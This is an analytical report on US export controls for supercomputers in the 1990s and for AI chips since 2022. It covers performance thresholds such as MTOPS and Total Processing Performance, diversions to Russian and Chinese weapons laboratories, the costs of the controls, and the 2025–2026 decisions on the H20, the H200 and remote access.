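The Commerce Department called foreign availability an outdated Cold War concept. GAO looked at what foreign manufacturers would sell, while the Stanford researchers looked at American machines that passed through dealers and second-hand markets. A used American server can be resold even if no foreign company makes a competing one. The researchers had shown that owners could easily expand a machine, but when GAO asked for cases in which countries of concern had expanded exported computers in breach of the rules, the agencies produced none.

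The 1998 defence act required reports to Congress that should have filled the gap in knowledge about rivals. In December 2000, GAO judged the reports on that year's February and August threshold increases inadequate. They covered only selected military uses, although the act called for all of them, and did not explain how any of those uses would affect American security.

Clinton's reports instead made the general arguments that military projects needed more than computer hardware, that there was little danger that most countries could put such machines to military use, and that the United States had to keep its lead in making processors and computers. These may all have been true, but they do not explain why the limit should be 28,000 MTOPS, the figure announced in August, rather than half or double that. If most countries could not put the machines to military use, then under the test,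 those countries should have had no threshold.

The administration's reports took their account of military uses from information in the 1998 follow-up. Congress was asking which countries could use fast computers productively for which purposes, but the follow-up had concluded that neither its researchers nor the US government knew enough to say.

Johnson told the senators that GAO had not tried to find the right threshold and lacked the means to judge whether the 1996 changes had harmed national security.

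### What the test can and cannot decide

The test is most useful for rejecting thresholds. A threshold below the speed of computers that rivals can easily buy will not keep that power from them, however dangerous its use. If no important application requires a speed between that of the computers rivals can get and that of the fastest ones on sale, no threshold has a purpose. A government can make both checks at a single date with fairly ordinary information, such as sales figures and interviews with its own engineers. The researchers thought the government could update the lower bound quickly and cheaply every year from trade publications and companies' sales estimates.

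Choosing a threshold within the valid range requires judgements that the test does not provide. The test counts applications but does not rank them, so a better weather forecast and a quieter submarine each appear as one point on a chart. The researchers said they were unsure whether the applications they had found justified controls as strongly as nuclear weapons, codebreaking and submarine hunting had during the Cold War. The test also does not measure the value of lost exports or determine how much military risk a government should accept to keep them.

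The test also sets a single cutoff, although controls lose their effect gradually. A buyer who evades a control may pay more, wait longer and do without the manufacturer's help, and the researchers counted such delays as a success for the policy. A threshold slightly below the lower bound could therefore still do some good. The researchers argued that this benefit shrinks quickly as machines become common, but they did not measure it, so the test can't be used to determine how far below the bound a control becomes pointless.

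Intelligence about rivals matters more than any of this, because it determines which applications count. Suppose the only application between 7,000 and 10,000 MTOPS is missile detection, and no rival can build the sensors. The upper bound then rises from about 7,000 to 10,000. The 1995 figures came from American military programmes, so they show what the United States would not have wanted to lose, but are weaker evidence of what Russia, China or India would have gained.

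The researchers proposed that officials list the military uses they wanted to prevent, and how much each mattered, before setting a threshold. Officials would then compare the full cost of doing the work on uncontrollable computers, including software and staff time, with the cost on controlled ones. An application would come off the list if the costs were similar, and stay if a rival could manage only with great effort and uncertainty. People who wanted looser controls would share the burden of showing that an application no longer belonged on the list.

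Such a list would also have allowed a better licensing test than MTOPS alone. The researchers suggested comparing a computer's memory, internal links, size and reliability with what the listed applications needed. Companies could then have exported a very fast machine without a licence if it had too little memory for any of the listed applications. They might have needed a licence for a slower machine that was small and robust enough for a warplane.

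## Did the controls keep computing power from weapons programmes?

Western controls probably kept the fastest computers out of Soviet weapons laboratories, and for most of the 1990s they kept large machines scarce in Russia, China and India. The evidence that they held back weapons development is much weaker. Some machines got through, several countries built their own, and nuclear weapons designers were often limited more by a lack of test data than by slow computers.

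### The Soviet Union

Soviet weapons scientists worked with slow computers. The Elbrus-2 of the mid-1980s, at 94 Mflops, was slower than the Cray-1 that Los Alamos had received in 1976, so Soviet users were about ten years behind. According to Goodman and colleagues, the largest Cray in the early 1990s peaked at 16 billion operations per second, while the Soviet MKP, which existed only as a prototype, peaked at 1 billion.

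In 1997 Viktor Mikhailov, Russia's minister of atomic energy, announced that a nuclear weapons laboratory had obtained American computers of about 4,500 MTOPS. He boasted that they were ten times faster than any previously available in Russia. If he was right, the best earlier computers there ran at about 450 MTOPS, while some American military researchers were using computers of more than 21,000 MTOPS.

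Experts disagree about how much of this gap the controls caused. Goodman and his American and Russian co-authors considered the controls a success and credited much of this to Western companies' refusal to deal with suspicious customers. In *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, Johnston (1998) also thinks the supercomputer controls worked until the mid to late 1980s, because smugglers would have struggled to move such large machines or keep them running without the maker's help.

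Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, are more sceptical of CoCom as a whole. They argue that the Soviet Union obtained much of the technology it wanted and fell behind because its economy could not make good use of it. By the early 1980s about a thousand KGB agents were working to steal foreign technology. In 1982 the CIA's deputy director said that Soviet intelligence had obtained about 75 per cent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands. The Defense Department estimated that such efforts had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later.

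These figures are weaker evidence against the controls than they seem. The 75 per cent is a share of what the Soviet Union had obtained and doesn't count what it had failed to get. One would also expect espionage to account for a high share if the controls were blocking ordinary purchases. The estimate of the shrinking lead came from a department that wanted stricter controls and so had a reason to emphasise leaks. Maurice Mountain, who ran the Pentagon's export control work, gave a more favourable estimate in 1978. He thought controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years.

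One of the best-known leaks was the 1983 diversion of VAX minicomputers made by Digital Equipment. Galeev and Sastry say that it directly boosted Soviet missile and aerospace design, but they do not show by how much. West German and Swedish customs officers seized part of the shipment that November. But even a small VAX could matter, since one would have been just enough to design the F-117A.

Soviet industry had serious problems of its own. Its factories could not reliably mass-produce chips with more than about 30,000 transistors, while Western manufacturers were putting over a million on a chip. Factory managers risked missing their production quotas if they tried new technology. Smuggled computers often went to the wrong place. Galeev and Sastry describe a truck factory, military plants, the state tourism operator and the Soviet Olympic Committee all pursuing the same IBM computer.

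These weaknesses explain why the Soviet Union could not build a Cray, but export controls were the main obstacle to its weapons laboratories buying one. A few dozen imported supercomputers would have transformed those laboratories without any improvement in Soviet factories. Weak domestic industry made the controls more effective, because it left the laboratories without a good substitute. The controls explain much less about why the industry was backward. Soviet designers knew the main trends in Western computing, and American and West German firms helped build the country's most advanced chip factory. Soviet security policy also discouraged the use of Western components.

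Even so, the Soviet Union built a nuclear arsenal to rival the American one. The Russian contributors to Goodman's paper, one of whom headed computational mathematics at the weapons laboratory Arzamas-16, thought that better models and algorithms had largely made up for slow hardware in high-priority work. They had professional pride at stake, but the arsenal suggests they were at least partly right. The controls probably slowed Soviet weapons designers and made their work more expensive, and perhaps led to extra test explosions, but nobody has measured the size of these effects.

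### American computers in weapons laboratories

After the Cold War, Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy tried to buy American supercomputers legally. In 1996 Hewlett-Packard and IBM applied for licences to supply it. Russian officials said they needed the machines to keep their warheads safe and reliable without test explosions. American critics feared that Russia would use them to design new warheads, and the Clinton administration refused both applications.

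Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, surprised American officials in February 1997 by announcing that his ministry had bought several Silicon Graphics computers for Chelyabinsk-70, a nuclear weapons laboratory. The company had not applied for a licence. It said the buyer had told it the machines were for environmental science, and that it had not recognised the laboratory's formal name, the All-Russian Scientific Research Institute for Technical Physics. Johnston points out that a 1995 Commerce Department directory listed the institute as a nuclear weapons facility, and that the institute's own website described its work on nuclear explosives. GAO calculated that the laboratory could reach 9,000 MTOPS, and possibly 14,000, by linking the computers, which would exceed even the limit for civilian buyers.

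Russia also obtained 16 IBM computers for Arzamas-16, where Soviet scientists had designed their hydrogen bomb. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty in July 1998 to 17 violations of export law and received the maximum fine, $8.5 million. The United States wanted the computers back. After two years of negotiation, Russia agreed to move them from the laboratory to a new commercial computing centre in the same town, which opened in October 1999, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson.

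In November 1997 Sun Microsystems recovered a computer from China after an American enforcement official became suspicious and alerted the company. A Hong Kong reseller had sold the computer to a Chinese scientific institute in December 1996, but it changed hands again before delivery and went to a different institute, in the city of Changsha, in March 1997. The reseller told Sun that the Changsha institute was a college. The Chinese trade ministry later said that the paperwork was fictitious and that the real buyer was a company with military ties, while McLoughlin and Fergusson describe the institute as a weapons research centre run by the Chinese army.

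All three transfers broke the rules, so a lower performance threshold would not have stopped them. The weak point was the check on the buyer, which the 1996 reform had largely left to sellers. An official reading a licence application might well have recognised the laboratory at Chelyabinsk. Gary Milhollin, who favoured strict controls, told Congress that the government would probably not have known about that sale if Mikhailov had not boasted about it. The three known cases are a poor guide to how many other machines were transferred illegally.

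### What the Cox committee found in China

The House inquiry led by Christopher Cox investigated how many American computers China had received and what it did with them. It counted as many as 603 high-performance computers, defined as those above 2,000 MTOPS. Companies exported 23 without licences in 1996 and 123 in 1997, and gave notice of another 434 in the first nine months of 1998. Officials had also approved licences for 23 more. The 1998 figure covers planned sales, so fewer machines may have arrived.

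About 77 per cent of the machines were rated below 4,000 MTOPS, a level the Stanford researchers had considered impossible to control since 1995. The two fastest, both sold under licence in 1998, were each rated at a little over 10,000 MTOPS. For comparison, Chinese buyers bought about 4.5 million ordinary personal computers and workstations that year.

The committee found that organisations developing missiles, submarines and military aircraft had obtained American machines. It judged that China had been using high-performance computers in its nuclear weapons work. But its evidence of access was much stronger than its evidence of use. McLoughlin and Fergusson summarise several other findings:

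- Chinese buyers were linking slower computers to get more power.
- Many state-owned companies had military ties, so a civilian buyer was hard to tell from a military one.
- Chinese students at American universities and federal laboratories might be gathering information on high-performance computing for their government's intelligence services.

American inspectors could do little to establish how exported computers were used. China agreed to inspections in June 1998, but only on narrow terms. It treated American requests as non-binding, insisted that a Chinese ministry carry out the inspection, and refused any visit more than six months after a computer arrived. By mid-November the two countries had completed one inspection under the agreement. An inspection could confirm that a computer was in the right building, but inspectors would have needed to study its internal records to learn what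 it had calculated.

The Clinton administration agreed that inspections were needed but argued that visiting every computer regardless of the owner's business would waste effort. In 2002, an official told Congress that about 700 inspections were outstanding. The same official also said that Chinese authorities had refused access to advanced computers with potential military uses. These refusals were more serious than the backlog.

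Johnston repeats a report from June 1997 that China had bought hundreds of computers rated at about 1,900 MTOPS and added processor boards to raise them above 2,000. But a year later American agencies could not give GAO any cases of illegal upgrades, so the report is weak evidence that this happened on a large scale.

### What was a fast computer worth to a nuclear programme?

The Energy Department's June 1998 study found that the answer depended on how far a country's nuclear programme had advanced. The complexity of the weapon mattered, but less than the quality of the country's test data. The table is based on GAO's summary.

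| Stage of the programme | Value of high-performance computers |
|---|---|
| A new nuclear state | Little, because personal computers are adequate for simple designs |
| India and Pakistan after their tests of May 1998 | Machines of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS had become more useful, because there were test results to compare with the calculations |
| China | The greatest potential benefit, above all under a ban on testing |
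| Russia | Less than for China, because of its long testing experience, but some help in checking that old warheads still worked |

Scientists check their simulations by simulating a past weapons test and comparing the result with what happened. If the results match, the scientists can have some confidence in predictions about similar weapons. The further a new design departs from anything they have tested, the less they can rely on the simulation.

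The speed required also rises steeply with the detail of the model. Designers can save a great deal of calculation by modelling a nuclear explosion in two dimensions instead of three. Computers of 2,000 to 10,000 MTOPS were useful for two-dimensional models, which could be enough for small changes to a tested design. Complete three-dimensional models required a million MTOPS or more, and China would have needed them to assess a major change without testing.

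The fastest American computers sold to China by 1998 had about one-hundredth of that speed. The controls therefore did not keep China from two-dimensional modelling, but China still had nothing close to the machines needed for the most demanding work. Export policy was only partly responsible, because almost nobody outside the American weapons laboratories had such a machine in 1998, and no manufacturer sold one as a standard product.

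The Commerce and Defense departments disagreed about what this meant for policy. Commerce argued that computing power was a secondary concern in much military work and that fast computers alone would not improve a country's arms industry. When asked for evidence, it cited only the 1995 Stanford study. Defense's official list of critical technologies described high-performance computing as essential to modern warfare and important for weapons of mass destruction. The Energy Department's findings on nuclear weapons support Commerce's view of new nuclear states and Defense's view of China. Neither Commerce nor Defense had comparable evidence about conventional weapons.

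### Did denial produce rival supercomputers?

Opponents of the controls often argued that a country refused a supercomputer would build its own. Their favourite example was India, a case that a lobbyist for the US Chamber of Commerce called "a horror story". Cray applied in 1990 for a licence to sell India a supercomputer, but the review was slow and the sale fell through in 1993. By then India had built its own, the PARAM, and was offering it for sale in competition with Cray.

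In 1988 India set up the centre that built the PARAM, so Cray's lost sale cannot have started the project. But India had already met American restrictions in the 1980s, when it wanted a more powerful Cray than the one the United States eventually let it have for weather forecasting. That experience probably encouraged the Indian government to pay for a machine of its own, and the long review would have given it little reason to stop.

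The PARAM also depended on imports. The early models used transputers, British microprocessors designed to link together easily. The manufacturer had made more than a million of them. Later models used American chips. India had avoided the controls on complete supercomputers by buying components, which were much harder to control. Its engineers still had to write the software that made the processors work together, which Goodman and his co-authors considered the harder part of building a large parallel machine.

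The PARAM was a limited substitute for a Cray. American officials estimated its performance at about 2,000 MTOPS, but India did not let them check. Supporters of the controls argued that the delay had slowed India's nuclear weapons work, but they offered no evidence for this. They also argued that no foreign competitor had gained the sale, which seems right. India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and the Energy Department thought that personal computers were enough for simple designs.

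The Soviet Union and China are even weaker evidence that denial creates competitors. Soviet scientists began developing digital computers in the late 1940s, before CoCom existed. China had faced Western controls since the early 1950s, so there is no earlier period of free trade to compare its Galaxy computers with. China wanted to make advanced technology at home for prestige and industrial policy as well as security.

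China also still depended on American suppliers in the late 1990s. Its Galaxy-III computer of 1997 used Western microprocessors. China announced a speed of 13,000 MTOPS for its latest Galaxy, but American officials could not confirm this. Foreign companies supplied nearly all the large parallel computers on the Chinese market.

In 2015 the United States stopped Intel from supplying chips to four Chinese institutions that built or ran supercomputers. American officials believed that two of the institutions' supercomputers had been used for nuclear weapons work. Intel's chips would have upgraded one of them, Tianhe-2, then the fastest computer in the world. In June 2016 China introduced an even faster machine, the Sunway TaihuLight, which used processors designed in China.

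The refusal did not cause China to build the TaihuLight. The machine appeared little more than a year later, too soon for China to have designed a processor and built the world's fastest computer around it in response, and China had already completed a Sunway machine with its own processors in 2011. The refusal did delay the upgrade of Tianhe-2, whose builders replaced the missing Intel chips with Chinese ones and finished well after the planned date. This gave Chinese chip designers a guaranteed customer.

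The Xeon ban did not cut off the supply of American processors either. Lind and Mastanduno report that the National University of Defense Technology, which built Tianhe-2, continued to obtain Intel's Xeon chips despite the ban. China's Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops nuclear weapons, bought Intel and Nvidia chips that were sold openly in China, some of them through the shopping site Taobao. Gregory Allen, a specialist on chip controls, called the ban "completely ineffective" at stopping sales through shell companies.

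In these cases, refusing exports seems to have strengthened programmes that governments already wanted. It worked best where local engineers could not make a good substitute, as in the Soviet Union, and worst where they could build one from ordinary chips.

### What did the controls cost?

The largest published estimate of the cost to American exporters is $9.3 billion a year, from a 1987 National Academy of Sciences report. Kuttner's *Industrial Policy in Reverse* cites the figure in arguing for much looser controls. The estimate covers the entire export control system, including machine tools and telecommunications equipment, so computer controls alone cost less. It also dates from the late Cold War, when about 40 per cent of American industrial exports needed some form of licence.

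Much of that cost came from delay. The government refused only 1 or 2 per cent of applications, but the average application took 54 days and one in twenty took more than 100. Japan's trade ministry usually answered in two or three days. About 90 per cent of applications for individual licences concerned sales to other non-communist countries, where American companies faced competitors with less paperwork. Some customers cancelled orders, and others avoided American suppliers because they weren't sure they could get spare parts or the next model.

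Estimates for computers in the 1990s are much smaller and differ from one another. The Council on Competitiveness, which favoured freer trade, reported in 1994 that the remaining controls on high-performance computers were reducing companies' sales by $640 million and employment by 12,240 jobs. In 1998 American manufacturers told GAO that they had lost no sales in tier 3 countries to foreign competitors. The two findings are partly compatible, because the limits rose sharply between 1994 and 1998 and GAO asked about sales lost to foreign rivals, which excludes sales that no company made.

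Licensing records suggest that the controls had a modest direct cost in lost sales to China. From January 1992 to September 1997, the Commerce Department rejected 100 applications to sell high-performance computers there, worth $11.8 million. In the 2004 financial year, companies applied for licences to sell China computer equipment, software and technology worth $35 million, less than a twentieth of their computer exports to China in 2004. But licence applications do not show the sales that companies never attempted. By 2004 only very fast machines needed a licence, so the $35 million is a poor guide to what stricter rules would have cost.

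The industry's broader argument was that export profits paid for the next generation of technology, and that the armed forces increasingly bought commercial equipment. If controls shifted sales to foreign competitors, those companies would have more to spend on research and might overtake American ones. Kuttner added that the controls were strictest on the newest products, where American companies had their greatest advantage. He thought it absurd that one part of the Pentagon was paying for advanced technology while another was stopping companies from selling it.

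Supporters of the controls replied that arming a rival made little sense as a way to stay ahead of it. Sales figures also supported their case on China, which was still a small market for American computer makers. High-performance computing did not depend on exports alone, since the federal government spent $1.8 billion on research in the field in the 2000 financial year.

The industry's argument that it needed export revenue to fund research was strongest for personal computers and microprocessors, where mass sales paid for each new design. Controls on these products, or on sales to friendly countries, could seriously damage research budgets. The argument was much weaker for the few hundred large machines a year going to China and Russia. By the late 1990s the rules mainly targeted those machines, and the best argument for exporting them was that the controls did little good.

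## How do AI chip controls set their thresholds?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of powerful AI chips, mainly to keep them from China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes the rules, and its main limit is on a chip's arithmetic speed. That limit stayed at 4,800 from 2022 to December 2026. Officials changed the rules around it many times, usually because companies had found a way past them or the president had made a trade decision, but they never raised the limit to account for ordinary chips catching up.

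### The October 2022 rule

The first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), required a licence to send a chip to China if it met two tests:

1. Its connections to other chips, apart from memory, could carry at least 600 gigabytes per second, counting both directions.
2. Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on, came to at least 4,800.

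A chip reached 4,800 with 300 trillion 16-bit or 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Exporters had to use the theoretical maximum and the highest speed in the manufacturer's brochures. Some chips can skip zeros in a calculation, which doubles their advertised speed, but that gain didn't count under the rule.

The limits matched the A100, an AI chip that the American company Nvidia launched in 2020. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and multiplying 312 by 16 gives 4,992. Its links carry exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Officials seem to have chosen the figures to catch the A100 and anything better, including Nvidia's new H100. Testing link speed made some sense because companies train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. It also left out gaming cards, which do a lot of arithmetic but have slow links.

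The bureau justified the rule by saying that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to design nuclear weapons and missiles, plan military operations and watch its own citizens. Officials would refuse most license applications. The United States acted without its allies, though the bureau promised to adopt a shared control if the allies agreed on one. In the meantime it relied on "foreign direct product" rules, which apply American law to goods that foreign factories make with American technology or software. Nvidia's chips come from factories in Taiwan, so a rule that covered only shipments from the United States would have missed most of them.

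For Iran, Syria and North Korea, the same rule set a much lower limit of 8 trillion operations per second, which some smartphones already exceeded.

### Total Processing Performance and performance density

Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers two new chips, the A800 and the H800. They did AI arithmetic as fast as the A100 and H100, but their links to other chips carried only 400 gigabytes per second. This was below the link-speed threshold, so they needed no licence. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap, after officials learned that some uncontrolled chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

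The October 2023 rule dropped the test of link speed, as the National Law Review noted. That alone was enough to catch the A800 and H800, since both were above 4,800 in arithmetic. Companies had also complained that they could calculate the old measure in several ways, so the bureau defined it more precisely and renamed it Total Processing Performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. In each step the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which is most of what a neural network does. Manufacturers count this as two operations, hence the 2 in the formula. If a chip handles numbers of several lengths, the exporter uses the length that gives the highest TPP.

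According to Nvidia's specifications, the H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulate steps. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 494.5 × 16, or 15,824, more than three times the limit. It works twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same. Like the old CTP measure, TPP counts operations on shorter numbers for less, but in direct proportion to their length.

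The bureau added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Only silicon with three-dimensional transistors counts towards the area. The H100 measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is 15,824 ÷ 814, or 19.4.

Officials included density to stop buyers from replacing one large chip with several small ones. Three chips with a TPP of 1,700 have a combined TPP of 5,100, but each is far below the 4,800 limit. Under the 2023 rule, a data-centre chip with a TPP of 1,700 escapes control only if its density is below 3.2, so it has to cover more than 531 square millimetres. Manufacturers can still make such a chip, but it uses a lot of expensive silicon for little performance.

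The two measures together define two groups of data-centre chips.

| Group | Chips covered | Sale to China under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|
| More powerful | TPP of 4,800 or more, or TPP of 1,600 or more with density of 5.92 or more | Licence needed, and normally refused |
| Less powerful | TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or TPP of 1,600 or more with density from 3.2 up to 5.92 | Seller notifies the bureau and may ship if officials do not object within 25 days |

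Exporters could not use the second route for sales to military users. For both groups, the bureau also extended the licence requirement from China and Macau to many other countries, including much of the Middle East and Central Asia. Officials expected to approve most sales to these countries, but wanted to review them first because Chinese companies had been buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad. The rules for China now also applied to any company headquartered there, wherever it was located.

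### Gaming cards and the H20

The density limits were low enough to cover many gaming chips, and the bureau expected them to cover more as chips improved. It therefore exempted any chip with a TPP below 4,800 that its maker had neither designed nor marketed for data centres. This was the only part of the 2023 rule that allowed for progress in ordinary chips. The rule still controlled gaming chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, but sellers could use the 25-day notification route.

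Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers launched in October 2022 at $1,599, was already above that limit. It performs about 330 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 5,285. The 2022 rule had not covered the card because its links were too slow, but the 2023 rule did. Nvidia then made a version for China, the RTX 4090D, with 11 per cent fewer processing cores and a TPP of about 4,707.

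The 4090D's performance density is still well above 5.92, so the same chip would belong to the more powerful group if Nvidia sold it for data centres. Its legal status therefore depends on what Nvidia says it is for. The bureau did not raise the limit for the next generation of cards either. The RTX 5090, released in January 2025, has a TPP of about 6,700, and Nvidia again made a slower version for China.

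The table applies both measures to Nvidia's main products, using the company's published specifications.

| Chip | Links (gigabytes per second) | TPP | Density | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Controlled from 2022 |
| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Free until the 2023 rule |
| H100 | 900 | 15,824 | 19.4 | Controlled from 2022 |
| H800 | 400 | 15,824 | 19.4 | Free until the 2023 rule |
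| RTX 4090 | 64 | 5,285 | 8.7 | Free until the 2023 rule |
| RTX 4090D | 64 | 4,707 | 7.7 | Free when launched, as a gaming product |
| H20 | 900 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Free until April 2025 |
| H200 | 900 | 15,824 | 19.4 | Controlled, with licences possible from January 2026 |

The H20 was Nvidia's data-centre chip for China after the 2023 rule. Its TPP of 2,368 was just below 2,400 and its density of 2.9 was below 3.2, so it did not even require notification. Nvidia stayed under both limits by cutting the chip's arithmetic performance to about 15 per cent of the H100's while keeping a large piece of silicon.

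But TPP does not count memory, and the H20 could read its memory at 4,000 gigabytes per second, faster than the H100's 3,350. A language model writes its answer a word or part of a word at a time, and for each one the chip has to read a large part of the model from memory. The H20 was much worse than the H100 for training models, but its faster memory meant it could compete in running them.

### Factories, memory and supercomputers

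Limits on chip exports cover only what China buys, so the United States also restricted what China could make. The 2022 rule controlled chipmaking equipment and required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories produce advanced chips, even with foreign equipment. It defined "advanced" by the manufacturing process rather than by the chip's speed. For processors and other logic chips, the threshold was roughly the 16- or 14-nanometre generation, which the leading manufacturers had reached in the mid-2010s. Separate thresholds applied to two kinds of memory chip.

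In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security added more equipment to its controls, extended the foreign direct product rules and began to control high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips placed next to an AI processor to feed it data quickly. The threshold for this memory is also a density, set at 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, and the controls apply above it, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Export Rules Get Nerdy Licensing Tweak*. Officials were worried about China's effort to build its own chip industry, and a Chinese company that designed a good AI processor would still need fast memory.

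Another gap was that a Chinese company could design a chip and have a foreign factory make it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025) required factories to presume that an advanced logic chip belonged to the more powerful group unless its designer was on an approved or authorised list, or the factory could show otherwise, for example by a low transistor count. PolicyRisk gives the limit as 30 billion transistors, rising to 35 billion for exports completed in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The H100 has 80 billion. Few, if any, of the other chip limits have scheduled increases.

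The 2022 supercomputer rule applies to a whole machine. Sellers need a licence for a range of goods, including chips otherwise too slow to need one, if they know the goods are going into a supercomputer in China. JD Supra quotes the legal definition of a supercomputer as a system with at least 100 petaflops of 64-bit performance, or 200 petaflops of 32-bit, in 41,600 cubic feet or less (about 1,200 cubic metres, the size of a large hall). A petaflops is a thousand teraflops, and about 1,500 H100s would reach the 64-bit figure. The 2022 rule also tightened restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations, including the four that the United States had cut off from Intel's chips in 2015.

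### Quotas for countries

In the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) extended chip licensing to the whole world. A small group of close allies could buy almost freely, and countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, remained shut out. Most other countries got a quota on the total TPP of the chips they imported. The standard quota was 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. The rule also controlled the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most capable closed AI models.

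The diffusion rule did not change the 4,800 limit. The rule was meant to control where large AI data centres were built and to make smuggling harder, since a buyer in an uncontrolled country could pass chips on to China.

Exporters never had to follow most of the rule. In May 2025, days before its main requirements were due to take effect, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an American law firm's account, attributes the decision to protests from industry and American partners. The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, and companies could not be sure which parts still applied.

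### The H20 and H200 decisions

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or other chips that matched the H20's memory or link speed. According to Nvidia, officials said they were concerned that the chips might end up in Chinese supercomputers. The government thus restricted a chip for qualities that the published thresholds did not cover, without changing the thresholds.

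Three months later Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licences. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the decision to a trade deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from the sales. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20. The chip had not changed between April and July, so the reversal resulted from trade bargaining.

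In December 2025 President Trump went much further and said he would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, which is nearly seven times the H20's, and faster memory than either. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, says the decision followed a summit with President Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

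The implementing rule, published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January, still required a licence for the H200 but ended the presumption that officials would refuse one. They would now consider each application to export a chip to China or Macau on its merits if the chip had a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. This was the first time that a published limit for AI processors had included memory speed. The H200 and a competing chip from AMD, the MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900, fall below both limits. Nvidia's newer B200 is well above them.

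Applicants had to meet several conditions:

- The chip was already on sale in the United States, and exports would not delay orders from American customers.
- The total TPP of a model sent to China would be no more than half the total that American customers had received since its launch.
- An independent American laboratory would test samples from each shipment in the United States.
- The buyer would not be a military user, would guard the chips, and would screen anyone who used them remotely.

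If American customers had received a million H200s, for example, Nvidia could send China up to 500,000. The more lenient policy covered only exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan had to pass through the US first. AsiaOne reports that the US government charged a 25 per cent tariff on these chips when they entered.

The bureau justified the change as securing the benefits of American leadership in AI. It did not argue that the H200 had become ordinary, which would have been a weak argument because the fastest gaming card had less than half the H200's TPP. The H200 was no longer Nvidia's best chip, which probably made the decision easier, but the main causes were trade policy and lobbying.

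Sales began slowly. *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026) reported the first deliveries in August 2026. In the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products from the Hopper family, which includes the H200. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said without giving a reason that the company was no longer shipping them and had no current plans to resume.

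Chinese policy had become at least as much of an obstacle as American policy. The United States had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but China restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each. According to Reuters, about 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Chinese approval. Most of these cannot be part of the $2.4 billion, because each H200 would then have cost at most $4,000, a small fraction of its actual price.

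### Overseas data centres

A Chinese company that could not import a chip could still rent one in another country. The bureau asked cloud companies for advice on this in 2023 but did not act until 16 November 2026, when it put an interim final rule on public display. The rule took effect three days later. An interim final rule applies while the government collects comments and decides whether to revise it.

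Under the rule, an exporter needs a licence to send controlled AI chips anywhere in the world if it knows that they will go into a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP to companies from arms-embargoed countries or Macau. A company counts if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered there, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese firm is included. Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s, a small number for training a leading model. The rule adds together data centres that share resources over a network, so operators cannot stay under the threshold simply by dividing a customer's work between sites.

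The rule also applies to later changes of use. A data centre in Malaysia that bought its chips for local customers would need a licence to rent more than the limit to a Chinese company. Data centres that already served such companies have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

Some reports simplify the rule. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), for example, says the rule treats remote access as an export. Morrison Foerster explains more precisely that the licence is for sending or transferring the chips, and that whether the exporter needs one depends on what the data centre does with them.

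The bureau also restored the earlier licence requirements for countries of concern and added five countries from which it feared chips would reach China: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. American-owned data centres there can be exempt, but the exporter must report the sales. The same rule formally removed most of the diffusion rule, including the control on model weights, and gave chip factories fewer ways to show that a chip was not for AI data centres.

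The rule's official purpose was to bring remote access into line with the limits on physical shipments. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) adds, unusually, that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Politics may have affected the timing. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Huang, who had resigned from Nvidia the week before. But officials had known about the remote-access gap for at least three years, and the rule closed it without changing the limit for any chip.

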